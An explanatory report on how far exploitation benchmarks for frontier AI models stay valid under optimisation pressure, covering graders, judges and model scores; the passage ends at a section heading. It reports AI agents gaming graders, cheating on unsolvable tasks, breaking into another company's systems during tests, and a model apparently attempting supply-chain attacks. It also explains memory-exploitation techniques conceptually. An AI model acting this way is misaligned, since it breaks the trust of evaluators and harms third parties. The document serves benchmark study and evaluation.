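# How valid are exploitation benchmarks for frontier AI models when developers optimise against them?

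## Exploits, benchmarks and the question of validity

An exploitation benchmark is a set of test tasks in which an AI system tries to turn a software flaw into a working attack. Developers of frontier models (the most capable models of their time), security vendors and government institutes run these benchmarks to compare models and to judge how dangerous a model could be if misused. Using benchmarks to judge danger has some legal weight, because Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to them as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025, *Measurement to Meaning*).

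In *ExploitGym*, a paper on the benchmark of the same name, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) call exploitation dual-use because a security team that can exploit a reported flaw knows how severe it is and which patch to ship first, while an attacker with the same tool needs less expertise.

A model's score on an exploitation benchmark can rise because the model has become better at attacking software or for other reasons, especially once developers train and tune with the score in mind. Telling these cases apart requires terms from computer security and psychological testing.

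### From a flaw to running code

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let someone break its security. Many of the vulnerabilities in these benchmarks are memory errors in programs written in C or C++, languages that rely on the programmer to keep data inside the space reserved for it. *Memory Safety Vulnerabilities*, a chapter of a Berkeley security textbook, gives a simple example. A program reads a user's text into an eight-byte slot without checking the text's length. The next byte in memory is part of a marker that records whether the user has logged in, so a ninth byte of text overwrites it. The program treats any value other than zero as "logged in", so the user can get in without a password.

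The textbook then puts something more valuable beside the slot, a function pointer, which is the stored address of code that the program will run later. If someone types a page of gibberish into this version, the overflow replaces the address with nonsense, the processor jumps to a place where there is no code, and the operating system kills the program. The gibberish is a crash input, meaning that it triggers the vulnerability but achieves nothing beyond crashing the program. (Many papers call a crash input a proof of concept; Wang and colleagues call it a proof of vulnerability.) Crash inputs are fairly easy to find. Fuzzers, programs that bombard software with generated inputs, have found them for years, and Lee and Brumley (2026), in *EXPLOITBENCH*, describe crash detection as a low bar among professional vulnerability researchers.

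To go further, the attacker works out which bytes of the input overwrite the stored address and chooses them so that the program jumps wherever the attacker likes. A controllable ability like this, which can be used to build an attack, is called an exploit primitive. Reading memory at a chosen address and writing to it are two others. *SoK*, a 2013 survey of memory attacks and defences by Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, sets out the general steps of an attack in a diagram. The diagram includes a loop in which one error corrupts a pointer and the corrupted pointer causes another error, which may be more useful to the attacker. Many rounds of this can turn a weak primitive into a strong one.

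Software makers have added defences along this path. These are usually called mitigations because they leave the flaw in place but make it harder to exploit. One mitigation, the stack canary, protects return addresses, the stored locations where a program resumes when a function finishes. The compiler places a secret value, the canary, next to the return address. An overflow that reaches the address normally overwrites the canary first, so the program detects the change and stops.

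An attacker who gets past that, or who has found an unguarded pointer as in the textbook's example, still needs an address to jump to. Address space layout randomisation (ASLR) puts code and data at unpredictable places in memory each time the program starts, so controlling the jump is of little use until the attacker has a further primitive that leaks an address.

The attacker also needs suitable code at the destination. The crude method is to send that code as part of the input. This works on an unprotected machine because computers hold instructions and data in the same memory with no tag to tell them apart, as the university course notes *Memory Corruption and Exploit Mitigations* explain. Modern processors can block this method by marking data areas as non-executable. Attackers responded by chaining together fragments of code that the program already contains. Szekeres and colleagues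 saw no policy that could stop this attack outright, since a program must be able to run its own code.

An attacker has achieved code execution when instructions of their choosing run. Even then, a sandbox can confine the compromised program to a small part of the machine. V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, has its own internal sandbox, so an attacker who corrupts an object there can at first read and write only within a restricted region of memory.

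An exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to gain something forbidden. It can be simple. The ninth byte in the login example is already an exploit, although it causes no crash and runs no foreign code. Exploiting hardened software like a browser, though, takes several distinct steps. Lee and Brumley describe these steps as a ladder on which each rung demands different reasoning and technical skill, so a model's record on the low rungs is weak evidence of how it would perform on the high ones.

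Benchmarks built on real software mostly use N-days, which are vulnerabilities that are already public and patched, because benchmark designers need to know the flaw exists. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not yet know about.

### Agents, harnesses and graders

A language model on its own produces text. To attack a program, it has to run commands, see the results and try again, so testers place it in a loop with tools such as a command line. A model working in such a loop is called an agent. The harness is the software around the model, which supplies the tools, manages how much of the past the model can see and limits time or cost. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. A score reported for a model is therefore, strictly,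 a score for that model with a particular harness.

In a typical task, the agent receives the source code of a vulnerable program, some information about the flaw, and an isolated computer to work on. It reads the code, writes an input, runs it, studies the crash and revises, perhaps for hours. A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, decides whether the attempt succeeded. The grader often looks for a flag, a secret value that only a successful attack should reach. ExploitGym creates a new flag for each target environment so that an agent can't rely on remembering it. Testers add up the graded attempts into a single headline score, which they use to report and rank the result.

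*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon of interest. In its example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. For an exploitation benchmark, the phenomenon would be the ability to exploit software, the task a collection of vulnerable programs, and the metric a count of captured flags. The arguments are about whether the count represents the ability, not whether the count is accurate.

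### Validity and reliability

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test for traits, such as personality, that they could not observe directly. A hacking benchmark that gives a point for every crash, for example, has poor construct validity as a test of exploitation.

The same benchmark might be an excellent test of reproducing bugs. Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of the meaning people attach to a score, not of the test itself. Salaudeen and colleagues build on this view with a framework that separates a measurement from the claims people base on it, and calls for stronger evidence as the gap between the two widens. Suppose an agent captures 60 flags in 100 tasks with ASLR switched off. It is a modest claim that the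 agent would do roughly as well on similar tasks, but the 60 flags do little to support the much larger claim that it can break into an up-to-date browser.

Reliability is the consistency of a score when someone repeats the test under the same conditions. If an agent captures 40 flags on Monday and 25 on Tuesday with nothing changed, the score is unreliable. Agents do vary from run to run, as Anthropic's guide stresses, and a small lead on a leaderboard may be no more than this variation. Consistency alone does not make a score valid: a crash counter can return the same figure every day and still reveal little about exploitation. (Security researchers also speak of the reliability of an exploit, meaning how dependably it works when the target's version or memory layout is uncertain. A score can be reliable while the exploits behind it are fragile.)

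Predictive validity is the degree to which scores forecast later outcomes outside the test. An exploitation benchmark would have predictive validity if models that scored higher this year produced more working attacks on real systems next year. NAAIMES, a network of government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union, defines the related concept of external validity in *Best Practice* (2026) as whether results under test conditions generalise to real-world conditions. If an agent succeeds only with the defences disabled, there is reason to doubt that its results would generalise.

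Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The sample covers all kinds of language-model benchmarks and ends before the main exploitation benchmarks appeared, so it shows only the habits of the field they came from. Official guidance is also new. In January 2026, the US standards institute, NIST, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". The NAAIMES document of July 2026 puts agent evaluations outside its formal scope. It says many of its practices should carry over to them, but leaves to other guides matters such as harness design and agent reliability,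 which are central to exploitation benchmarks.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law originated in a 1975 article on monetary policy, in which the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular form, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", when writing about audits of British universities in 1997. She credited the idea to Keith Hoskin.

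Goodhart's original claim was only that a regularity tends to break down under pressure. The popular version is stronger and suggests that a benchmark becomes worthless as soon as a developer targets it. For exploitation benchmarks, the regularity would be that models with higher scores are better at attacking software. Optimisation pressure means training, tuning or selecting models and harnesses to raise a particular score. This may weaken the link between score and skill a little, a lot or hardly at all. How much it does so is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the mechanism, of which later writers have distinguished several.

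Salaudeen and colleagues cite research in which training methods that raised performance on several benchmarks also tended to raise it on new, real-world tasks. But they also warn that when a benchmark does not measure the capability developers care about, further training may amount to "teaching to the test".

### An inflated score and a misread score

Critics of a high score often conflate two claims. One is that the score is higher than the model's ability warrants. The other is that the score is accurate but measures a different ability from the one people assume.

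Messick called the cause of inflated scores "construct-irrelevant easiness", which arises when the material happens to be familiar to the test-taker or stray clues give the answer away. In a hacking test, the familiar material might be a published exploit in the model's training data (contamination), and the stray clue might be a loophole in the grader that gives the model credit without completing the task (reward hacking). An inflated score should fall on fresh tasks of the same kind with the loophole closed.

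Replacing a benchmark's tasks with new ones does not correct a misinterpretation of its scores. An agent might, without cheating, produce crash inputs for most of a thousand bugs and do just as well on a thousand new ones. Its skill would be genuine, but its scores would not show whether it can defeat ASLR or escape a sandbox, because no task required either. Messick calls this construct underrepresentation, meaning that a test is too narrow for the ability in its title. The remedy is a test that requires the missing skills. The agent might do well on that test, so the original benchmark's failure to measure exploitation is not evidence that the agent cannot exploit vulnerabilities.

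Developers can cause either problem by optimising against a benchmark. Training a model on the answers inflates its score. Developers can also, without cheating, train a model on thousands of crash-reproduction tasks until it is very good at them. Its score then still accurately measures crash reproduction, but it is weaker evidence of exploitation ability than the same score from a model without that training.

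Scores can also understate a model's ability. A model may refuse a task on safety grounds or run out of time, and NAAIMES warns that evaluators underestimate models when they test them only under default settings. ExploitGym does not count a captured flag as a success if the agent used a vulnerability other than the assigned one. This rule makes sense for testing whether an agent can exploit a particular flaw, but it undercounts successes if the aim is to learn whether the agent can break in.

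### The main benchmarks, 2024 to 2026

The 2024 benchmarks, NYU CTF (200 challenges) and Cybench (40), took their tasks from capture-the-flag competitions, in which hackers solve purpose-built puzzles. In 2025, CVE-Bench and BountyBench, with 40 tasks each, used known vulnerabilities in real web applications instead. BountyBench's tasks came from bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reported flaws.

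*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) increased the scale, with 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 software projects, and mainly requires agents to produce an input that causes a crash. Two benchmarks that followed in May 2026 go beyond crashes. *ExploitGym*, which has the same first author as *CyberGym*, contains 898 tasks drawn from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, and requires code execution. *ExploitBench* has only 41 vulnerabilities, all in V8, and records which stage of exploitation an agent reaches on each.

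## What the tasks ask an agent to do

The same bug can produce very different tasks, depending on what the agent is given and what it must achieve. Suppose a video decoder has a flaw that lets a malformed file overwrite memory. In CyberGym, the agent is given a description of the flaw and must write a file that crashes the decoder. In ExploitGym, the agent is given the crashing file and scores only if it runs unauthorised code. The two benchmarks do share bugs, since Wang and colleagues took many of ExploitGym's from CyberGym's collection.

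| Benchmark (tasks) | Where the tasks come from | What the agent gets | What it must produce | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU CTF (200), Cybench (40) | Hacking competitions | A puzzle and its files | A flag | Whatever the puzzle's author built in |
| CVE-Bench (40), BountyBench (40) | Known flaws in web applications | A web application, with more or less information about the flaw | A working attack | The application's own |
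| CyberGym (1,507) | Memory errors in 188 software projects | Source code and a description of the flaw | A crash input | Hardly matter, since a crash completes the task |
| ExploitGym (898) | Bugs in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel | Source code, a description and a crash input | Code execution | Off in the main results; testers can switch them on |
| ExploitBench (41) | V8 bugs reported since 2024 | Source code, a description and the patch | As many of 16 steps towards code execution as possible | On |

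### Puzzles and web applications

The designer of a capture-the-flag puzzle plants a flaw and knows how to exploit it, and the programs are small compared with real software. A good score on Cybench or NYU CTF is therefore evidence that an agent can spot a planted weakness and complete an attack, but weaker evidence that it could find its way around a large codebase whose programmers were trying to keep flaws out. Competitions also mix exploitation with cryptography, forensics and other subjects, so the total score doesn't measure exploitation alone.

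The flaws in web applications mostly differ from the memory errors described earlier. An application might pass a visitor's text to its database as a command, or send a file without checking who requested it. Stack canaries and ASLR do little against attacks on these flaws, and an attacker doesn't need to know how the program lays out its memory. An agent could therefore be very good at web attacks but very poor at exploiting a browser engine.

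*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 flaws from 25 open-source systems, whose finders had been paid between $10 and $30,485. It has separate tasks for detecting, exploiting and patching each flaw, and varies how much the agent is told. With no hints, the agent is in effect looking for a zero-day, while with full details it only has to exploit a particular flaw. The team wrote and checked its own exploits and patches, so an agent's failure on an exploit task can't be due to the task being impossible.

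In May 2025, OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI patched 90% of the BountyBench flaws but exploited only 32.5%. The BountyBench researchers' own agents exploited between 40% and 67.5% and patched between 45% and 60%. How well an agent patched flaws was evidently a poor guide to how well it exploited them. CVE-Bench looked harder at first. Lee and Brumley cite a best result of 13%, or about five of its 40 tasks.

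A newer web benchmark withholds more. In BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* (2026), agents attack 100 private practice targets without source code or hints, and each target counts only if the agent completes a chain of four steps. On 25 November 2026 the best of 31 tested configurations, Claude Opus 5, had solved 22. The models are much newer than those in the BountyBench results, but the scores are lower because the agents get less help and have to do more. (BB Arena sells targets of this kind for AI training, which gives it a reason to present them as hard.)

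### Starting from a description

CyberGym's bugs come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously runs fuzzers on open-source software. OSS-Fuzz compiles the programs with sanitizers, checks that stop a program at its first memory error. Sanitizers make a crash easy to confirm, but they also prevent exploitation because the program stops before an attacker can use the corrupted memory.

To succeed on CyberGym, an agent has to read unfamiliar code, work out how outside data reaches the flawed line, and craft an input that gets there. Exploit developers and defenders checking a bug report do this too. The benchmark tests this skill across a wide range of software, but it doesn't test what an agent could do after the crash.

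### Starting from a crash

Two groups independently wanted to test what an agent can do after it crashes a program. According to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), Nico Schiller at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy had begun a prototype in early 2026 when one of CyberGym's creators came to give a talk. The groups learned that they had similar plans and began working together.

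ExploitGym rebuilds the OSS-Fuzz programs without sanitizers, so that a memory error no longer stops the program automatically. Each task comes with the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers a crash. ExploitGym can also supply the patch, but withholds it by default to make the conditions more realistic. The agent develops its attack against a remote copy of the program, which it can reset after a failed attempt.

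The benchmark has 520 tasks on ordinary programs, such as the video tool FFmpeg and the encryption library OpenSSL, 185 on V8, and 193 on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In the kernel tasks, the agent starts as a confined, unprivileged process and has to break out. Wang and colleagues removed some easy ways to win. For instance, they left out script interpreters that already let a user run system commands, because an agent could attack these without corrupting any memory.

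One of their case studies shows how much work it can take to turn a crash input into an exploit. The input crashed only a debugging build of V8 and produced a harmless error message on the normal build. GPT-5.4 worked out which feature of the input had confused V8's compiler and rewrote the input so that the normal build read beyond the end of an object. It used this small leak to gain the ability to read memory at any address, and then to execute code. When the researchers switched the defences back on, GPT-5.4 could no longer achieve code execution.

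Success on ExploitGym is good evidence that an agent can turn a known crash into an attack on real software, but not that it could have found the bug. Success with the defences off is also limited evidence about modern systems, which normally have them on.

### Starting from a patch

ExploitBench gives the agent the patch but no crash input. This is close to a real threat, because a patch shows where the flaw was and an attacker can use it to attack people who have not yet updated. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes how GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, turned public Firefox fixes that had not yet shipped to users into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

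The agent in ExploitBench also gets V8's source code and a set of debugging tools. It has 300 turns, and in each turn it thinks once and uses one tool. Lee and Brumley limited turns rather than time because a model on slow or busy servers would get less done in the same time, whatever its ability.

The tasks divide exploitation into 16 steps in five tiers. The agent first has to reach the patched code, and then trigger the bug. In the third tier it gains exploit primitives inside V8's sandbox, and in the fourth it gains primitives that work outside the sandbox. In the top tier it takes control of the program, ending in code execution.

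In May 2026, the eight publicly available models that Lee and Brumley tested routinely reached the code and caused crashes. Only GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox, and only on one bug. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, achieved code execution on 18 of the 41 bugs. Counting only crashes would have made the public models look much closer to Mythos Preview than they were, while counting only code execution would have given nearly all of them zero and hidden their partial progress.

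The tradeoff for this detail is a narrow set of tasks. All 41 bugs are in V8, and each is worth 2.4 percentage points. Knowledge of V8's internals may help little against a Linux kernel. Both ExploitBench and ExploitGym also run V8 in a bare command-line shell, whereas Chrome puts the process that runs it inside a further sandbox. Code execution in either benchmark is therefore a large part of an attack on a browser, but not all of it.

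### ExploitGym's scores, with and without defences

In the May 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues gave each agent one attempt of up to two hours at each task, with the defences off. They then turned the defences on and reran the tasks that an agent had solved. The table shows how many tasks the two strongest models solved.

| Model and setting | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total (898) |
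|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, defences off | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, solved tasks with defences on | 25 | 17 | 3 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5, defences off | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 |
| GPT-5.5, solved tasks with defences on | 10 | 3 | 8 | 21 |

GPT-5.4 came next with 54 successes, and none of the other four models had more than 15.

The totals mostly reflect the ordinary programs, which make up 58% of the tasks. Mythos Preview is well ahead overall, but GPT-5.5 exploited nearly twice as many kernel bugs, so someone who cared mainly about attacks on Linux would rank GPT-5.5 higher. Wang and colleagues treat success on the kernel as an especially important sign of advanced ability, partly because other processes keep disturbing the memory the attacker is trying to arrange.

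They also describe V8 as substantially harder than ordinary programs. That is true for the weaker models, which exploited hardly any V8 bugs, but the leading models did about equally well on both. Mythos Preview solved 20.6% of the tasks on ordinary programs and 20.5% of those on V8, while GPT-5.5 solved 13.7% and 14.6%. These rates don't show which domain is harder, because the domains may contain different shares of bugs that nobody could exploit.

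With the defences on, Mythos Preview kept 29% of its successes and GPT-5.5 kept 17.5%. Some of the agents that still succeeded defeated ASLR by overwriting only part of an address, so they did not need to know the rest. Others escaped V8's sandbox with techniques that human researchers had already published.

With the defences on, the agents retried only the tasks they had already solved, so the figures of 45 and 21 are not scores on all 898 tasks. A full run could have added a few successes. The drop from 157 to 45 may also exaggerate the effect of the defences. Agents vary from run to run, so some of the 112 lost successes might have disappeared on a second attempt even with the defences off.

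Mythos Preview's V8 results show how much the choice of tasks matters. In ExploitBench, it achieved code execution on 44% of the bugs with every standard V8 defence on. In ExploitGym, its 17 successes with defences on are 9% of the V8 tasks. Part of the gap arises because Wang and colleagues reran only solved tasks. The ExploitBench agent also had the patch and worked under a different limit. Many of ExploitGym's bugs came from an automated fuzzer, and the models exploited these less often than bugs that people had reported. Neither percentage therefore measures the overall share of V8 bugs that Mythos Preview can exploit.

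Scores have risen quickly since May. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised for security work, on 5 November 2026 and reported an ExploitGym score of 48.5%, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber, scored 32.1%.

On 27 November the Chinese team MopMonk AI released a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash that it had trained further for security work. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported that the model solved 211 tasks and ranked among the top seven on the leaderboard (*国产安全大模型的最强扫地僧！跨越从发现到利用漏洞的天堑*, 2026).

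The outlet gives 211 tasks as 24.3%, which fits a total of 869 tasks, not the paper's 898. The difference is small, but two ExploitGym percentages may not have the same denominator. No whole number of successes out of 898 or 869 rounds to OpenAI's 48.5%, which may be an average over several runs or come from a different selection of tasks.

### Tasks that may have no solution

Some memory errors are useless to an attacker who wants to run code. A flaw might, for example, always make a program read from an invalid address and crash, without giving the attacker any control. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that ExploitGym may contain such bugs. They did not write an exploit for every task because doing so would have been extremely difficult, though they see an advantage in that models can't have memorised solutions that don't exist. Some of the kernel tasks are known to be exploitable because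 they come from kernelCTF, a Google programme to which researchers submit working exploits.

OpenAI investigated the problem after a security incident during its own ExploitGym tests in July 2026. Across many attempts, no model had produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Agents stuck on these tasks were more likely to look for ways to cheat.

A higher estimate, that 30 to 40% of the tasks are unsolvable, also circulates. It comes from a July 2026 blog post, *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, whose author asked ExploitGym's creators by e-mail. They estimated that 60 to 70% of the tasks were solvable with the defences off. The creators know the benchmark well, but their figure is an informal estimate, not a count.

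The creators' estimate is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding. If models have correctly answered 700 tasks, then at least 78% are solvable, which is above the top of the creators' range. The creators may have been too pessimistic, or some of the 700 answers may not be proper solutions because the agent exploited a different bug or cheated. OpenAI's count deserves more weight because it is based on actual runs.

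The true share could be much lower, since a task that nobody has solved may still have a solution. One working exploit proves that a bug is exploitable, but proving that it isn't would require ruling out every possible way of using it. In May 2026, all the runs in the ExploitGym paper together, including some with a six-hour limit, had solved 239 tasks and left 659 unsolved. OpenAI later counted only 198 unsolved tasks, so at least 461 of those 659 had since been solved, subject to the same doubt about what counts as correct.

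OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a system of agents that finds Linux kernel bugs, exploits them and writes patches. With GPT-6 Cyber, the system produced working exploits for 948 bugs, compared with 166 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol in the same harness, according to Bot Mutiny. Some of the gap may come from the newer model finding more bugs. Even so, it would have been rash to conclude from the older model's failures that the other bugs were harmless.

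Of the 898 tasks, 198 have not been solved by any model. Excluding them raises every model's score by the same factor, about 1.28, so the ranking does not change. Mythos Preview's 157 successes, for example, are 17.5% of all 898 tasks and 22.4% of the remaining 700.

However, the smaller denominator changes as models improve. If a future model solved 50 of the 198, the denominator would grow to 750 and Mythos Preview's score would fall to 20.9%, although nothing about Mythos Preview had changed. The count of 157 would stay the same, so it is safer to report that count with the full number of tasks, and to state separately how many tasks no model has solved.

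Impossible tasks matter more as scores rise. If all 198 were unsolvable, the highest possible score would be 78%, and GPT-6 Cyber's 48.5% would be more than three-fifths of that maximum. Scores would eventually have to level off, which people could mistake for a slowdown in the models' abilities. With the defences on, the maximum is presumably lower, but nobody knows by how much.

ExploitGym also gives no credit to an agent that correctly recognises an impossible task. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they judged a bug unexploitable, and these attempts count as failures even though some of the judgements may have been right. *VEX-Bench* (Zhang, 2026) tests this judgement directly. The agent must decide whether a known flaw in a software library makes a project that uses the library exploitable, and "no" can be the correct answer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored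 about 80% on a measure that penalises both missed dangers and false alarms. Security experts had labelled all 75 cases in advance, which is much harder to do for memory errors like those in ExploitGym.

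## How a grader decides that an exploit worked

A grader can give credit to an agent that did not do the task, or withhold it from one that did. Making a grader stricter usually makes the first error less common and the second more common, and the main benchmarks differ quite a lot in how they balance the two.

### Comparing crashes

CyberGym's grader runs the agent's input on two builds of the program, one from just before the patch and one from just after, both with sanitizers. The agent succeeds if the old build crashes and the new one doesn't. Testing the new build helps rule out unrelated memory errors, which are common in large programs. The patch usually leaves these in place, so an input that triggers one will crash both builds.

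The comparison can still accept the wrong bug. Suppose a patch makes a video decoder reject every file with an impossible frame size. Such a file might crash the old build through a different error later in the file, which the patched build never reaches. The grader would count this crash as a reproduction of the assigned flaw. When building CyberGym, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to filter out patches that fixed more than one issue, which reduces the problem but wouldn't catch a case like this.

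The comparison can also reject useful work. If the patch was incomplete, an input that triggers the assigned flaw may still crash the patched build and receive no credit. Wang and colleagues traced inputs that crashed patched or current versions of the software to 10 zero-days and 17 incomplete patches (18 in the paper's abstract). Maintainers would surely find these inputs more useful than another copy of a known crash.

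Some vulnerabilities don't produce a crash that a grader can compare. Lee and Brumley found this with bugs in V8's just-in-time compiler, which translates JavaScript into machine code while a page is running. These bugs make the compiler produce wrong code that may run without any visible error, so sanitizers and crash comparisons tend to miss them, but an attacker may still be able to use them. Even when a bug does cause a crash, the crash may come only after the model has made progress on an exploit. In one run on a flaw in WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers run alongside JavaScript, Claude Mythos Preview had working exploit primitives before it produced a crash that the grader recognised.

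### Capturing a flag

In ExploitGym's tasks on ordinary programs, the vulnerable program runs as a user with few rights. That user can't read the flag directly, but a small helper program on the machine, catflag, runs with administrator rights and prints it. Someone who can only send data to the vulnerable program has no legitimate way to start catflag, so an agent that returns the right flag has almost certainly made the vulnerable program run something it shouldn't.

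The V8 tasks work in a similar way. In the GPT-5.4 case study, the agent first tried to read the flag file directly, which failed on the remote target. It then had to take control of V8 and make it launch the helper. In the kernel tasks, the flag is on a disk that even a process with administrator rights inside its own container cannot access, so the agent has to defeat the kernel's protections.

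Flags suit a large benchmark because the same design works for a video decoder, a browser engine and a kernel. However, a captured flag shows only that the agent gained access, not how. ExploitGym runs V8 in a standalone shell that normally has built-in functions for reading files and running system commands. Wang and colleagues had to remove these functions because an agent could have used them to collect the flag without any exploit.

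Designers don't always find such openings in advance. Some tasks in CVE-Bench require the agent to make a web application contact an outside server. An agent based on GPT-4o, by then a fairly weak model, kept passing a complicated task of this kind. *CVE-Bench v2.0* explains that the agent had contacted the server directly over the test network. The benchmark's developers changed the server to accept traffic only from the web application. This change affected three tasks, and agents' success rates fell by up to 10%.

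Wrong rejections can come from faults in the grading software. *The CVE-Bench Grader Gap* (Bulanek, 2026) describes an agent that reported critical flaws on several CVE-Bench targets but received no credit. The grader had returned a server error instead of evaluating those runs, and the harness recorded the error as a failed attack. Bulanek runs a security company and was testing the agent, so he had a reason to look for missing points, but others can easily check the fault. Some of the failures behind CVE-Bench's low published scores may therefore be grader errors.

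A port of Lee and Brumley's benchmark to Inspect, a widely used testing framework, treats a missing or malformed grade as an error instead of a zero. But a run in which the model refuses the task also becomes an error, because the model never submits anything. Testers then have to report refusals separately, or a model that refuses the hardest tasks could look better than it is.

A flag gives no credit for partial progress, but it does reward exploits that seldom work. ExploitGym's agents can reset the target, so an exploit has to succeed only once. If it works 20% of the time, ten tries give an 89% chance of a flag. Some agents got past ASLR partly by guessing a few unknown bits of an address, which takes several attempts. Whether this is a fault depends on the attack. An attacker who can retry unnoticed loses little by using an unreliable exploit, but real attackers may get only one attempt,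 as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic's account of its results on these benchmarks.

### Adding a judge

A captured flag doesn't show which vulnerability the agent used, so ExploitGym adds a second stage. An AI agent acting as judge receives the vulnerability's description, the original crash input, the finished exploit and a full record of what the tested agent wrote and ran. The flag counts as a success only if the judge decides that the exploit used the assigned vulnerability.

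The judges threw out a large share of the flags in the May 2026 results.

| Model | Flags captured | Successes | Share of flags that counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 78% |

The choice of rule changes how far apart the top models look. Mythos Preview is 8% ahead of GPT-5.5 on flags but 31% ahead on successes. The rule also affects how fast models seem to improve. GPT-5.5 captured 145 more flags than GPT-5.4, but only 66 of those extra flags counted as successes, and the rest came from breaking in some other way.

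The results depend heavily on the judges, so their accuracy needs checking. Wang and colleagues used two judges, one built on GPT-5.5 and one on Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the researchers independently examined 59 runs that had captured a flag, and settled their disagreements. They dropped one run because neither could decide about it, and found that 30 of the other 58 had used the assigned flaw. The GPT-5.5 judge's verdicts matched theirs on all 58 runs, and the Claude judge's on 56. In both of its errors, the Claude judge accepted an exploit for an unrelated bug.

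These are good results, but 58 cases can't rule out a modest error rate. A judge that was wrong 5% of the time would still get all 58 right about once in 20 tries. The experts also checked only whether the exploit triggered the intended code, so the comparison didn't test how well the judges reject copies of known public exploits, which they are also supposed to do.

The judges seem a little less accurate in the full results than in the sample. They disagreed on 19 of 313 flag captures, or 6%, and human reviewers decided those cases. In roughly half of the disagreements, the GPT-5.5 judge accepted an exploit that the Claude judge rejected. In each of these cases, either the GPT-5.5 judge was too lenient or the Claude judge was too strict. Neither kind of mistake had appeared among the 58.

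The 313 captures don't include those by Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Anthropic ran those two models, and only the Claude judge scored them. In the expert sample, that judge had wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 unintended exploits. At that rate, about 5 of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be errors. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be as high as 23% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which would mean about 21 errors. Mythos Preview would still have about 136 successes, more than GPT-5.5. The lack of a second judge therefore makes the figure of 157 less certain but probably doesn't change the ranking.

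### Whether an unintended route is a failure or a finding

Mythos Preview captured 69 flags by unintended routes, and GPT-5.5 captured 90. In the runs of this kind that Wang and colleagues read, the agent usually found a more useful flaw near the assigned one while studying the code, and switched to it. Less often, it judged the assigned flaw unexploitable and searched for a new one, in a few cases by running a fuzzer.

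They still count these runs as failures, for two reasons. Old software often contains several flaws, some much easier to exploit than the assigned one, so a raw count of flags would partly measure how many easy bugs the software had. A defender also learns nothing from such a run about how serious the assigned flaw is.

Unintended captures matter a great deal for judging how dangerous a model is, because an agent that finds a better flaw by itself has shown that it can discover vulnerabilities as well as exploit them. ExploitGym's tasks require only the ability to exploit them.

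But some unintended captures are less impressive, because the benchmark runs old versions of software and a model may remember flaws in them that have been public for years. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* relays an example that OpenAI gave when reporting the model's ExploitBench results. Astra failed to exploit the assigned bug, remembered a different known one, and used that to run code. This would be useful against outdated software, but it is little evidence of how Astra would do against an up-to-date target.

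At the other extreme, an agent may use a flaw that nobody knew about. OpenAI also tested Astra on 20 V8 vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August 2026, and the model discovered two zero-days and used them in an exploit. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) presents this as evidence of the model's ability, and the company was reporting the flaws to the software's maintainers. A grader that checked only whether the agent had used the assigned bug could have rejected the most important result of the test.

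Such results would be most informative if they gave flags and successes side by side, as the ExploitGym paper does, and then sorted the unintended routes into remembered flaws and newly found ones. Running each exploit on the latest version of the software would partly sort them, since an exploit that still works there relies on a flaw that nobody has fixed. A check of this kind revealed CyberGym's zero-days. Sorting would not make it acceptable for an agent to leave the target altogether, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into another company's systems during ExploitGym runs.

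### ExploitBench's sixteen proofs

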